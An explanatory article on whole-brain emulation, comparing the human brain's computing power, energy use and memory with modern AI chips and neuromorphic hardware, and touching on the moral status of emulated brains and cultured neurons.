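# Brain-like computer hardware, whole-brain emulation and the ethics of computing with human brains

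## Brains, brain emulations and computers made with brain cells

Computer chips now perform roughly as many operations per second as some estimates give for a human brain. Neuroscientists are working towards whole-brain emulation, which means copying a brain's inner workings into software, and other researchers grow human neurons on electronic chips and try to compute with them. If a machine the size of a brain can compute as much as a brain, does anyone still have a reason to copy or use a human brain? If someone does, what must they not do to it?

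### What a brain is made of

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It receives signals on branching extensions called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. The signal is usually a spike, an all-or-nothing pulse of voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second. The axon meets other neurons at narrow gaps called synapses. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the axon releases a chemical that crosses the gap and slightly raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage. That neuron adds up the changes from all its synapses and fires a spike of its own when the total passes a threshold.

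Real nervous systems are more complicated than this. Some neurons signal with graded voltages and rarely spike, some pass current directly to their neighbours, and hormones and small proteins change how whole groups of neurons respond, over seconds or hours. Synapses also strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with experience. Learning and memory depend on the processes that produce these changes, called update rules.

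The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The best count is 164 trillion, give or take 17%, but it covers only the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, so the whole brain must have more than 100 trillion. That count implies around ten thousand synapses per cortical neuron. Individual neurons are slow. In recordings from patients, they typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest, and perhaps 10 to 20 times a second or more when a task engages them.

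The widely quoted figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four brains, all from men between 50 and 71, and reconstructed the individual counts as roughly 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. With only four brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely could not explain the gap. Age, brain weight or undetected laboratory errors might account for it, but among the five women the heavier brains did not have more neurons. Counts also vary between people. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, compares three studies of the cortex alone, in which individual counts varied by a factor of about two or more.

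An uncertainty of a few tens of billions of neurons matters little when comparing brains with machines, because estimates of the brain's computing speed vary far more. Engineers rate chips in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second, and there is no agreed way to express a brain's performance in that unit. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (2019) cites older estimates of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, a thousandfold range.

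The brain's size and power use are better established. Ritchie, Cox and colleagues (2018), in *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain*, analysed scans of 5,216 people aged 44 to 77 and found a mean brain volume of 1,116 cubic centimetres in women and 1,234 in men, so 1.2 litres is a reasonable round figure. The usual figure for power, which *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) repeats, is about 20 watts. Dividing a system's operation count by its volume or power gives its processing density. The two measures can rank the same machines differently, since a compact chip may also use a lot of power.

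A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Biologists published the first in 1986, piecing it together from several specimens of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 300 neurons. Even a perfect connectome of a human brain would not be a working copy of one, because a connectome leaves out a lot, including how strongly each connection acts. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often didn't follow the routes predicted from the anatomy, because some of them travel outside the synapses.

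### Copying a brain and imitating one

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, borrowed the distinction between emulation and simulation from computer science. A simulation matches what the original does, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of that behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. In computing, an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level workings of another machine, so that a laptop can run software written for an old games console, for example. For brains, they proposed scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running it.

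They also give a stricter version. Treat the brain as a system with a state x(t) at each moment. The next state depends on the current state and the input I, by some rule f, and the output O depends on the state, by some rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model has its own state X and its own rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a closely matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f when each brain state is paired with exactly one model state. A model with an unrelated F that produced the right outputs through a cleverly built G would only be a simulation.

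The strict definition is too demanding if taken literally. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until two runs have nothing in common, so no model of a brain could match the original spike for spike. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker test, which a model passes if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that passed would behave in a way the person could have behaved, but it couldn't reliably predict what that person would do.

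Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary records only a tiny part of what the writer's brain contains, and a great many different brains could have produced the same pages. More computing power does not help, because the missing facts are not in the text.

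People in the field still use the word "simulator" loosely. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, in May 2026 that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour by other means. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a co-author of the same report, does not count language models even as simulators and compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without copying the feathers and muscles of birds. Under either usage, a language model is not an emulation.

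The phrase "at some chosen level of detail" is harder to settle. Nobody knows whether copying every neuron is enough for a faithful copy, or whether it also needs the supporting cells around them or individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a matter for experiment and propose a scale with seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, and plasticity (how far the connections can change). The scale runs from random wiring with no plasticity to, near the top, a complete connectome whose connections grow and die back. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. They judge whether a model is an emulation separately from how accurate it is, so a model can be a genuine emulation but a poor one. The Asimov Press essay has a shorter list: a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and hormone-like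 systems, the neural activity that results, and changes in wiring with use. No existing model had all four when the essay was published.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that people could emulate a brain without understanding it. A complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part responds from moment to moment might be enough, just as a person can copy a text in a language they can't read. They therefore distinguish a brain emulation from a mind emulation, which is accurate enough to produce the experiences of a mind, and from a person emulation, which reproduces one particular mind. If they are right, a team could build a brain emulation without knowing whether it was also a mind emulation.

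### Four things that compute

Ordinary AI on chips consists of artificial neural networks, whose units only loosely resemble neurons. Their connection strengths come from training on data, and their wiring is not copied from anyone's brain.

An emulation on chips might run on the same processors, but its structure comes from a biological brain. If it is good enough to be a person emulation, it has the memories and character of the person emulated.

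Cultured human neurons on a chip are living cells that carry a donor's genes but none of the donor's memories. They sit in a dish on electrodes that send them signals and pick up their responses. A device that uses those responses to perform a task is a living-neuron computer.

A whole human brain outside a body is a person's original brain, with equipment doing the work of the heart and lungs. It retains the wiring the person acquired over a lifetime, so if it still functions, the person may still be there.

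The two most important differences between these systems are whether they compute with living human tissue and whether they inherit the organisation of somebody's brain. A system can have either feature without the other. A dish of neurons is human tissue but doesn't inherit anyone's past, while an emulation can do so without containing any cells. The label "human" is therefore a poor guide on its own to how much is at stake. For the same reason, it is useful for some purposes to group an emulation with a surgically removed brain as disembodied brains, meaning whole brains that lack their original bodies, whatever they are made of.

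### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that it can be wronged. Someone who smashes a borrowed laptop wrongs its owner, not the laptop. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral status if there is at least some reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the consequences for anyone else. Utilitarians take this to mean that the animal's welfare must count in the sum that decides which action is best. Other philosophers hold that some reasons to act for a being's sake come before any such sum and can conflict with it, and that whoever ignores them wrongs the being. Some of them also recognise a highest grade, full moral status, which brings a very strong presumption against killing a being or experimenting on it, even to save several others. According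 to *Moral status*, a bioethics chapter from Cambridge University Press, only beings with interests can have moral status, meaning beings for whom things can go well or badly, which explains why paintings and cars do not have it. Theories differ on what else is required, and so on whether an emulation or a dish of neurons could have moral status.

### Could it be built, would anyone want it, and may they?

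Whether a human brain emulation could be built and whether anyone would want one are separate questions, and evidence about one is often mistaken for an answer to the other. Feasibility is a matter for neuroscience and engineering. According to the Allen Institute article, an emulation is a few decades away and would need something like an entire data centre. Demand depends on what the emulation is for and what else can do the same job.

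The Asimov Press essay describes how its author became more confident that brain emulation is feasible but less sure of one reason for pursuing it. In 2023 the author found the idea of emulating a brain absurd. After a year of research, including on cheaper ways to trace neurons, the author came to think that people now alive would see a human brain running on a computer. The author's original motive was AI safety, in the hope that AI built from human brains would share human values. But by then AI was advancing so fast that the author was less sure this plan would work.

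There would still be other reasons to emulate brains, though a fast chip would not help equally with all of them. Sandberg and Bostrom expected copyable brains to have an immense economic impact, but ordinary AI competes directly with them as a source of cheap skilled work. They also mention back-up copies of particular people, which ordinary AI cannot provide for the same reason that the diary model cannot recall the childhood memory. Medical researchers hope to test treatments for conditions such as Alzheimer's disease on a digital brain, so they need a model that goes wrong in the way a brain does. A fast chip would help them run such a model but not work out what to put in it.

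Neither of the other two answers settles whether running an emulation is permissible. Surgeons can remove a healthy kidney, and many patients want one, but nobody may take it from an unwilling donor. The technical literature gives little help because most of it deliberately leaves the question out. The workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap avoided ethics, and the report by Zanichelli and colleagues excludes both ethics and consciousness. Technical facts still matter, since what a builder owes to an emulation may depend on how much of a mind the chosen level of detail preserves. But even if chips became so cheap that nobody had a commercial reason to run an emulated person, anyone already running one would owe that person the same as before.

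## How modern chips compare with the brain in processing density

A chip can match the brain on one measure of density and fall a thousandfold short on another, so the comparison needs four measures. Two measure arithmetic, in operations per second per litre and per watt. The others are how much data the machine stores per litre and its memory bandwidth, which is how fast that data reaches the part that computes with it.

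The arithmetic measures require an operation count for the brain. There is no agreed way to get one, so researchers instead estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do the brain's work.

### How many operations the brain's work takes

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) considered four methods of answering that question and consulted more than 30 experts.

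The mechanistic method multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate and by the few arithmetic operations a computer needs to mimic the effect of one spike at one synapse. The physicist Max Tegmark's version, which Carlsmith cites, multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and one spike per second to get 10^15. Other estimates made the same way range from about 10^12 to 10^17, mostly because of different assumptions about synapse counts and firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence, because they will all be wrong if counting spikes at synapses is the wrong approach. Carlsmith finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible by this method.

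The functional method starts from a part of the nervous system whose job a machine can already do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled that up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, since the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody is sure what the visual cortex is doing.

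The limit method gives an upper bound based on the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. A brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 10^22 bits per second. The communication method estimates how many signals per second the brain's connections can carry, then multiplies that by the ratio of arithmetic to communication in existing computers. The research group AI Impacts used it to estimate 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith reports but did not vet.

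Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required below 10%. The estimate is of how much computation would suffice, and the minimum could be lower. It covers only the brain's inputs and outputs, so it leaves aside consciousness and personal identity. An emulation that copies the brain's mechanisms in detail could need far more.

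In the LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) assumes that a synapse is active about once every two seconds and does the equivalent of fewer than ten operations each time. With 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, that gives between 5 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^15 operations per second. This is well within Carlsmith's range, but it relies on the same multiplication. Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had argued in 2015 that such calculations leave out most of the brain's computation. Dendrites produce their own spikes, which makes a single neuron resemble a small artificial neural network. Taking this into account, Dettmers estimated about 10^21 operations per second.

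Carlsmith knew of the higher estimates but found the reasons for going lower stronger. Carlsmith also noticed that some experts trust a simple model until evidence shows that it leaves something out, while others assume that all the biological detail matters until somebody proves otherwise. A complete working model of even a small nervous system would help to decide between these views, but in 2020 nobody had one that behaved like the worm *C. elegans* across a wide range of situations. Any comparison of chips with the brain therefore has to allow for a ten-thousandfold uncertainty about the brain's computing power.

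### A current chip against the brain

The speed of NVIDIA's Rubin, an AI processor that NVIDIA lists as in full production, depends on the number format. A number takes up 64 bits in the usual format for precise scientific work, 32 bits in a general-purpose format, 16 bits in a common AI format, and as few as 4 bits in the newest. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can multiply many more of them at once. According to NVIDIA's datasheet of June 2026, Rubin peaks at 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 5 × 10^16 with 4-bit numbers, almost 400 times as many. The 4-bit figure is "sparse", meaning it includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Without them, the peak is 3.5 × 10^16.

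The datasheet's performance projections assume 1,800 watts per chip. Dividing the peaks by that figure, and the brain's supposed operation count by 20 watts, gives this comparison:

| Number format | Chip, FLOP/s | Chip, FLOP/s per watt | If the brain does 10^13 | If the brain does 10^15 | If the brain does 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse | 5 × 10^16 | 2.8 × 10^13 | chip ahead 56× | brain ahead 1.8× | brain ahead 180× |
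| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | 9.7 × 10^12 | chip ahead 19× | brain ahead 5× | brain ahead 510× |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^12 | chip ahead 4× | brain ahead 23× | brain ahead 2,300× |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10^14 | 7.2 × 10^10 | brain ahead 7× | brain ahead 690× | brain ahead 69,000× |

At 16 bits, one Rubin is as fast as 400 brains, four brains or a twenty-fifth of a brain, depending on which estimate of the brain's speed is right. The winner per watt differs between the first and second columns of verdicts in every row except the last. The low-precision rows are arguably fairer. Cannell cites measurements suggesting that a synapse's strength carries only about 5 bits of information, so requiring 32-bit arithmetic from the chip credits the brain with precision it may not have.

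The actual power draw may be higher. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reported a final rating of 2,300 watts, which would lower the chip's per-watt figures by about a fifth if its peak speeds stayed the same.

Much of the headline improvement in NVIDIA's chips since 2022 comes from using shorter numbers. NVIDIA rates its 2022 flagship, the Hopper-generation H100, at 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit work. At 700 watts, that is 9.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s per watt, a third better than Rubin. Rubin is more efficient at matrix multiplication, where it reaches about three times its ordinary 32-bit rate by combining lower-precision steps. At 16 bits, the H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s, which already matched Carlsmith's central estimate. Rubin is four times as fast at 16 bits, but it uses more than two and a half times the power.

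Comparisons by volume depend on what counts as the machine. Rubin has two pieces of silicon that do the computing. Chipmaking equipment can print at most about 8.6 square centimetres in one exposure, and silicon dies are less than a millimetre thick, so the pair takes up less than 2 cubic centimetres. But a litre of silicon working that hard would give off roughly a megawatt of heat. In practice four Rubins share a flat, liquid-cooled tray, and 18 trays go into a rack along with power supplies and networking. The rack in GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* measures 1.2 by 0.6 by 2.3 metres, which is 1,656 litres for 72 chips. At 16 bits, against a brain of 1.2 litres:

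| What counts as the machine | Litres per chip | FLOP/s per litre | If the brain does 10^13 | If the brain does 10^15 | If the brain does 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare silicon | under 0.002 | over 2 × 10^18 | chip ahead 240,000× | chip ahead 2,400× | chip ahead 24× |
| Share of a tray slot | 8 | 5 × 10^14 | chip ahead 60× | brain ahead 1.7× | brain ahead 170× |
| Share of the rack | 23 | 1.7 × 10^14 | chip ahead 21× | brain ahead 5× | brain ahead 480× |

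Even the rack figure overstates the chip's processing density, because it leaves out the coolant pumping unit, which stands outside the rack. GIGABYTE says the rack uses up to 240 kilowatts, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts. At 240 kilowatts, the rack delivers 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt at 16 bits, about half as much as the chip alone.

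The brain's volume of 1.2 litres also excludes the lungs, heart and skin, which supply and cool it. A whole body takes up about 70 litres and uses about 100 watts at rest. If the whole body is counted, and the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, the rack has 12 times the body's processing power per litre, but the body has about eight times the rack's per watt. The brain's advantage in energy is therefore more robust than its advantage in space, at least at that figure.

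### Memory and the memory wall

All these figures assume that the processor never has to wait for data. Carlsmith states this assumption explicitly and warns that FLOP/s alone can't show whether a computer could do what a brain does.

The brain's synapses both store and process information. At 5 bits each, 100 trillion synapses hold about 60 terabytes, or roughly 50 terabytes per litre. A Rubin chip has 0.288 terabytes of fast memory, about a two-hundredth of the brain's total. The whole rack has 75 terabytes if its slower main memory is included, or 0.045 terabytes per litre, more than a thousand times less than the brain. Flash drives store data far more densely, but they deliver it too slowly to keep a processor busy.

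Sixty terabytes is also a low estimate, because it covers the strength of each synapse but not which two neurons the synapse joins. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated that storing all the synapses in a brain simulation would take 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich could not store that much, so his simulation recomputed the brain's anatomy at every time step.

Limited memory bandwidth reduces the chip's advantage further. The June datasheet lists Rubin's bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, and NVIDIA's current product page lists 19.2. If each synapse strength takes up one byte and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition before fetching the next, then at 19.2 terabytes per second the chip performs about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 1% of its 16-bit peak. At Carlsmith's central estimate, that is about a twenty-fifth of a brain, compared with four brains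 at the chip's peak.

AI companies get round this by fetching each number once and using it for many customers' requests together. Cannell applies the same method to a brain-sized network. A single graphics chip of 2021 was fast enough to run one but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A thousand chips would provide the memory and enough computing power to run a thousand copies side by side, though each copy would still use far more energy than a brain because so much data has to be moved. An owner who wanted only one copy would have no use for the extra computing power.

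Engineers call this imbalance the memory wall, and it has been growing for decades. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, found that over 20 years the peak speed of server hardware grew 3-fold every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, peak speed grew by a factor of about 59,000, memory bandwidth by about 110 and connection bandwidth by about 29.

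The newest chips do not all follow the trend. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's Rubin at about 2.8 times that of its predecessor, while arithmetic speed with 16-bit numbers rose only 1.6-fold. With 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, speed rose about 3.5-fold, so the gap between speed and bandwidth widened again. NVIDIA's engineers design around this problem, and in their technical account of Rubin they describe modern AI work as limited by memory and communication as well as by peak arithmetic.

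In a brain, each synapse both stores and applies a connection's strength, so only spikes have to travel, and each spike a neuron sends serves thousands of synapses. On a large graphics chip, memory sits about 3 centimetres from the processor. Cannell estimates that reading 10^15 bits across that distance takes about 3,000 joules, so a network that needed all of them 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts on reading alone. The brain moves about ten thousand times less data over comparable distances.

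The 300-kilowatt estimate applies if the chip reads every synapse on every cycle. Most neurons are silent most of the time, so software that fetched only the connections of neurons that had just fired would move much less data. It would still need to store all 60 terabytes. In Rubin's fast memory, that takes about three racks, which draw 720 kilowatts at full load, as much as 36,000 brains.

### How close the brain is to physical limits

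If the brain is a wasteful computer, chips might one day overtake it by a huge margin on every watt. If it is nearly as efficient as physics allows, they cannot. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. Adding two numbers and then discarding the originals erases information, for instance, so an ordinary computer pays this cost constantly. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A 20-watt brain could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If it performs 10^15 operations per second, it spends nearly seven million times the one-bit minimum on each. That agrees with a 1998 estimate by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues, cited by Carlsmith, that synapses and neurons use 10^5 to 10^8 times the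 thermodynamic minimum.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, saw a roughly millionfold gap as a sign of how far machines could surpass us. Cannell argues that the real gap is about tenfold, because the bare Landauer figure is the wrong standard for a working machine.

Landauer's minimum energy at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts. According to Cannell, a switch working at that energy gives the wrong answer 49% of the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong 1% of the time, and reliable switching takes about 1 electronvolt.

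Cannell also holds that a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, which is more than flipping a bit, and represents the result as a quantity of charged particles. Random variation blurs this quantity, so more precision takes many more particles, and matching 8-bit precision takes around 100,000. Across all the synapses in a brain, this uses between 0.1 and 1 watt. The wiring uses another 0.1 to 1 watt, because a signal loses energy along every nanometre of an axon, just as it does along a copper wire. The total is 0.2 to 2 watts, which is 5 to 50 times less than the essay's figure of 10 watts for the brain.

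The same reasoning explains why neurons are so slow. Chips switch and transmit signals about a million times faster, but Cannell calculates that a brain sped up a thousandfold would need about 10 kilowatts. The brain could not easily have evolved to be smaller either, because one a tenth as wide with the same heat output would reach about 1,180 kelvins without active cooling.

Few people had checked these claims in detail, and another forum member announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The most direct challenge came in 2023, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, which disputes each step:

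- A reliable switch has to hold more energy than Landauer's minimum, but it does not have to throw that energy away. A suitable machine could recover most of it.
- Physics does not require anyone to multiply with clouds of particles. A digital 8-bit multiplication needs to erase no more than 16 bits, at a cost below 0.32 electronvolts, while the method Cannell describes takes about 6,000.
- Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for nothing.

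Cannell replied that the limits in *Brain Efficiency* apply to conventional computers, which, like brains, turn the energy of every signal into heat. A machine that recovered this energy would be a reversible computer, which hardly anyone is trying to build. In the discussion that followed, Cannell agreed that the phrase should have been "limits for conventional computation" throughout.

Given that concession, the claim that the brain is near the limit is wrong as a statement about the laws of physics, or at least unproven. It is more persuasive as a forecast about the kind of chips that factories now make, and it fits the figures for Rubin. Cannell estimated that the graphics chips of 2021 used about 30 times the brain's energy for similar throughput and were one or two orders of magnitude from their own practical limits. Rubin at 16 bits is 23 times less energy-efficient than the brain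 if the brain does 10^15 operations per second. However, neither side's argument limits the total amount of computing. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a company can make up for less efficient chips by making more of them, and Cannell replied that this takes time and money. A buyer who cares about the work and not the electricity bill may not need a machine as efficient as a brain.

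### Chips built like brains

Some engineers have tried to avoid the memory wall by copying the brain's layout in neuromorphic chips. These chips store connection strengths beside the circuits that use them, and their artificial neurons exchange spikes and do little work when no spike arrives. Intel delivered its largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024. It has 1,152 processors in a case the size of a microwave oven, supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Sandia reports in *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* that the system is ten times faster and 15 times denser than its 50-million-neuron predecessor.

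The layout gives Hala Point the fast memory access its designers intended. Its memory bandwidth is 16,000 terabytes per second, according to Intel's announcement as reprinted in wallstreet:online's *Intel Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic System to Enable More Sustainable AI*. Per watt, that is nearly 600 times the bandwidth of Rubin's main memory, though Rubin also has small on-chip memories that are much faster. Hala Point's advantage in arithmetic is much smaller. Data Center Dynamics' *Intel unveils 1.15bn neuron neuromorphic system Hala Point* gives its efficiency as up to 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, about one and a half times Rubin's 8-bit figure.

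Intel compares Hala Point's neuron count with that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex. This overstates how close the machine is to a brain, because it has about 110 synapses per neuron, while a human brain averages more than a thousand. Synapses are the better measure because they do most of the brain's computation and hold most of its memory. Hala Point supports about 50 million synapses per watt, and the brain supports at least 5 trillion, a hundred thousand times as many. Running 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 Hala Points and 2 megawatts. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, announced in August 2025, has more neurons, over 2 billion, but its roughly 100 billion synapses draw about 2,000 watts, so it supports about as many synapses per watt as Hala Point.

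Part of the gap may come from the choice of material. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta (2026) argues that the generality that makes digital computers useful also makes them inefficient. A program can run on any suitable machine, whatever it is made of, so it can't exploit the quirks of a particular material. Brains did not evolve to run portable software, and they rely on the shapes of particular proteins and on how certain molecules bind to each other. Even neuromorphic chips leave out that chemistry and copy only the electrical spikes. If the chemistry does a large share of the brain's computing, reproducing it in silicon takes extra operations, while living cells do it with almost no added work.

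Some philosophers answer that any computation can in principle run on any material. Chirimuuta accepts this for formal systems but doubts that the brain is one, and is in any case asking about the resources a computation needs. The record of neuromorphic chips so far supports Chirimuuta on efficiency. The further conclusion that human-like AI will probably need living tissue or radically new hardware follows less easily, because a machine can do the same task by a different method and use more power. The efficiency argument gives engineers a reason to try computing with living neurons, although cells in a dish need power-hungry support equipment.

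## What running a whole human brain on computers would take

Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is for a computer that can do the brain's work by any method. Such a computer can omit details that don't affect the answer and replace a whole circuit of neurons with a simpler calculation. An emulation has less freedom because it must reproduce how each state of the brain leads to the next. If the chosen level of detail includes synapses, the emulation must store and update every one, even where a more efficient program could do the same work without them.

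The computing power and memory needed depend mostly on how detailed the emulation is, and nobody knows how much detail is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, with memory of between 5 × 10^15 and about 10^28 bits. A single Nvidia H100 GPU reaches the lower speed at 16-bit precision, while the upper speed would take 250 trillion of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs.

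Models towards the upper end track a cell's proteins as well as its electricity. Chemists can also simulate individual atoms, but even on special hardware these simulations cover a few millionths of a second at most. The channels in a neuron's membrane often take thousandths of a second to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect atomic simulations to supply numbers for simpler brain models, not to run a brain directly.

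They work out the cost of two such simpler models. In the first, each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. It has a single voltage u, which incoming current pushes up and which drains back towards a resting value:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t).

Here I is the current from the synapses, R is the resistance of the cell's membrane, and τ sets how quickly the voltage drains away. When the voltage u reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets u. Simulating a neuron this way takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, or between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons, not counting synapses.

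The second model divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own voltage, and calculates how sodium and potassium channels open and close. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the equations for this in 1952, after experiments on the giant nerve fibre of a squid. With several compartments, the model can include the dendritic spikes that Dettmers thought simpler counts leave out. Its synapses also change over short periods, because spikes use up a stock of resources that takes time to recover. A synapse that has just been active may therefore have a weaker effect than one that has had time to recover.

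Both models omit the supporting cells and hormone-like signals. They also omit long-term changes in synapses, so an emulation of either kind could not form new memories. A faithful copy might need hundreds of compartments per neuron, so the second model's requirements are not an upper limit.

### From a shortage of speed to a shortage of memory

The usual way to run the five-compartment model is to divide each second into 10,000 steps and update everything at every step. One synapse takes about eight operations per step, or 80,000 per second, so 170 trillion synapses take 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Each neuron takes about 3.5 million operations per second, and together they add only 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

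Zanichelli and colleagues compare this load with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by the AI company xAI, whose theoretical peak is about 10^20 FLOP/s. That figure overstates the cluster's usefulness for this task, because the peak comes from circuits that multiply large, dense grids of numbers, whereas the connections in a brain are sparse and irregular. At the H100's ordinary 32-bit rate, 100,000 chips provide 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about half of what the model needs.

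Memory bandwidth is a further constraint. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, reading every synapse's data 10,000 times a second means moving 27 million terabytes per second. That would use the full memory bandwidth of 1.4 million Rubins.

Almost all of this work is unnecessary. If a neuron fires once a second, its synapses carry no spike in 9,999 out of 10,000 steps. Between spikes, a synapse's variables return to their resting values along a known exponential curve, so the program can ignore the synapse until a spike arrives and then update the variables in a single calculation. This takes about 100 operations per spike. At one spike per second, the synapses need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 800 times less than before.

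Simulating the neurons still takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, because their voltages change continuously, and this is now nearly all of the computation. A less favourable calculation gives about 10^18 FLOP/s. It assumes three spikes per second, triples the computation for each synaptic event to allow for scattered memory access, and doubles the total to allow for long-term learning. So the emulation would take 300 to 1,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate.

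At that point memory becomes the main constraint. A silent synapse requires no operations but still takes up memory, and 170 trillion synapses at 16 bytes each fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Variables for long-term learning would roughly double that, but shorter number formats would bring the total down to 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and a Rubin has 288.

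| What the machine must supply | Amount | H100s | Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, updating every synapse at every step | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 210,000 | 110,000 |
| Arithmetic, updating synapses only when spikes arrive | 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s | 4,500 to 15,000 | 2,300 to 7,700 |
| Fast memory | 3 to 5 petabytes | 37,500 to 62,500 | 10,400 to 17,400 |

Holding the synapses would therefore take several times more chips than the arithmetic requires. The Rubins would fill about 145 to 240 racks, which at full load draw 35 to 58 megawatts, as much as two to three million brains. Engineers could reduce the number of chips by moving quiet synapses to the racks' slower memory, though this would slow the emulation somewhat. They could also delete the weakest synapses, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still behave properly afterwards. If a faithful emulation needed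 hundreds of compartments per neuron, arithmetic could become the limit again.

### Simulations with as many neurons as a brain

Researchers have run models with 86 billion neurons of the simpler integrate-and-fire kind. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) describes one with 47.8 trillion synapses that ran on 14,012 graphics chips. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is the slowest result.

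The team based the wiring on brain scans of one of its members. Such scans can't show individual neurons. They divide the brain into about 24,000 small blocks and show how strongly the blocks connect to one another. The program then picked connections between individual neurons at random to match those strengths. Each neuron in the cortex received 1,000 synapses, which may be a tenth of the true number, and each neuron in the cerebellum received 100.

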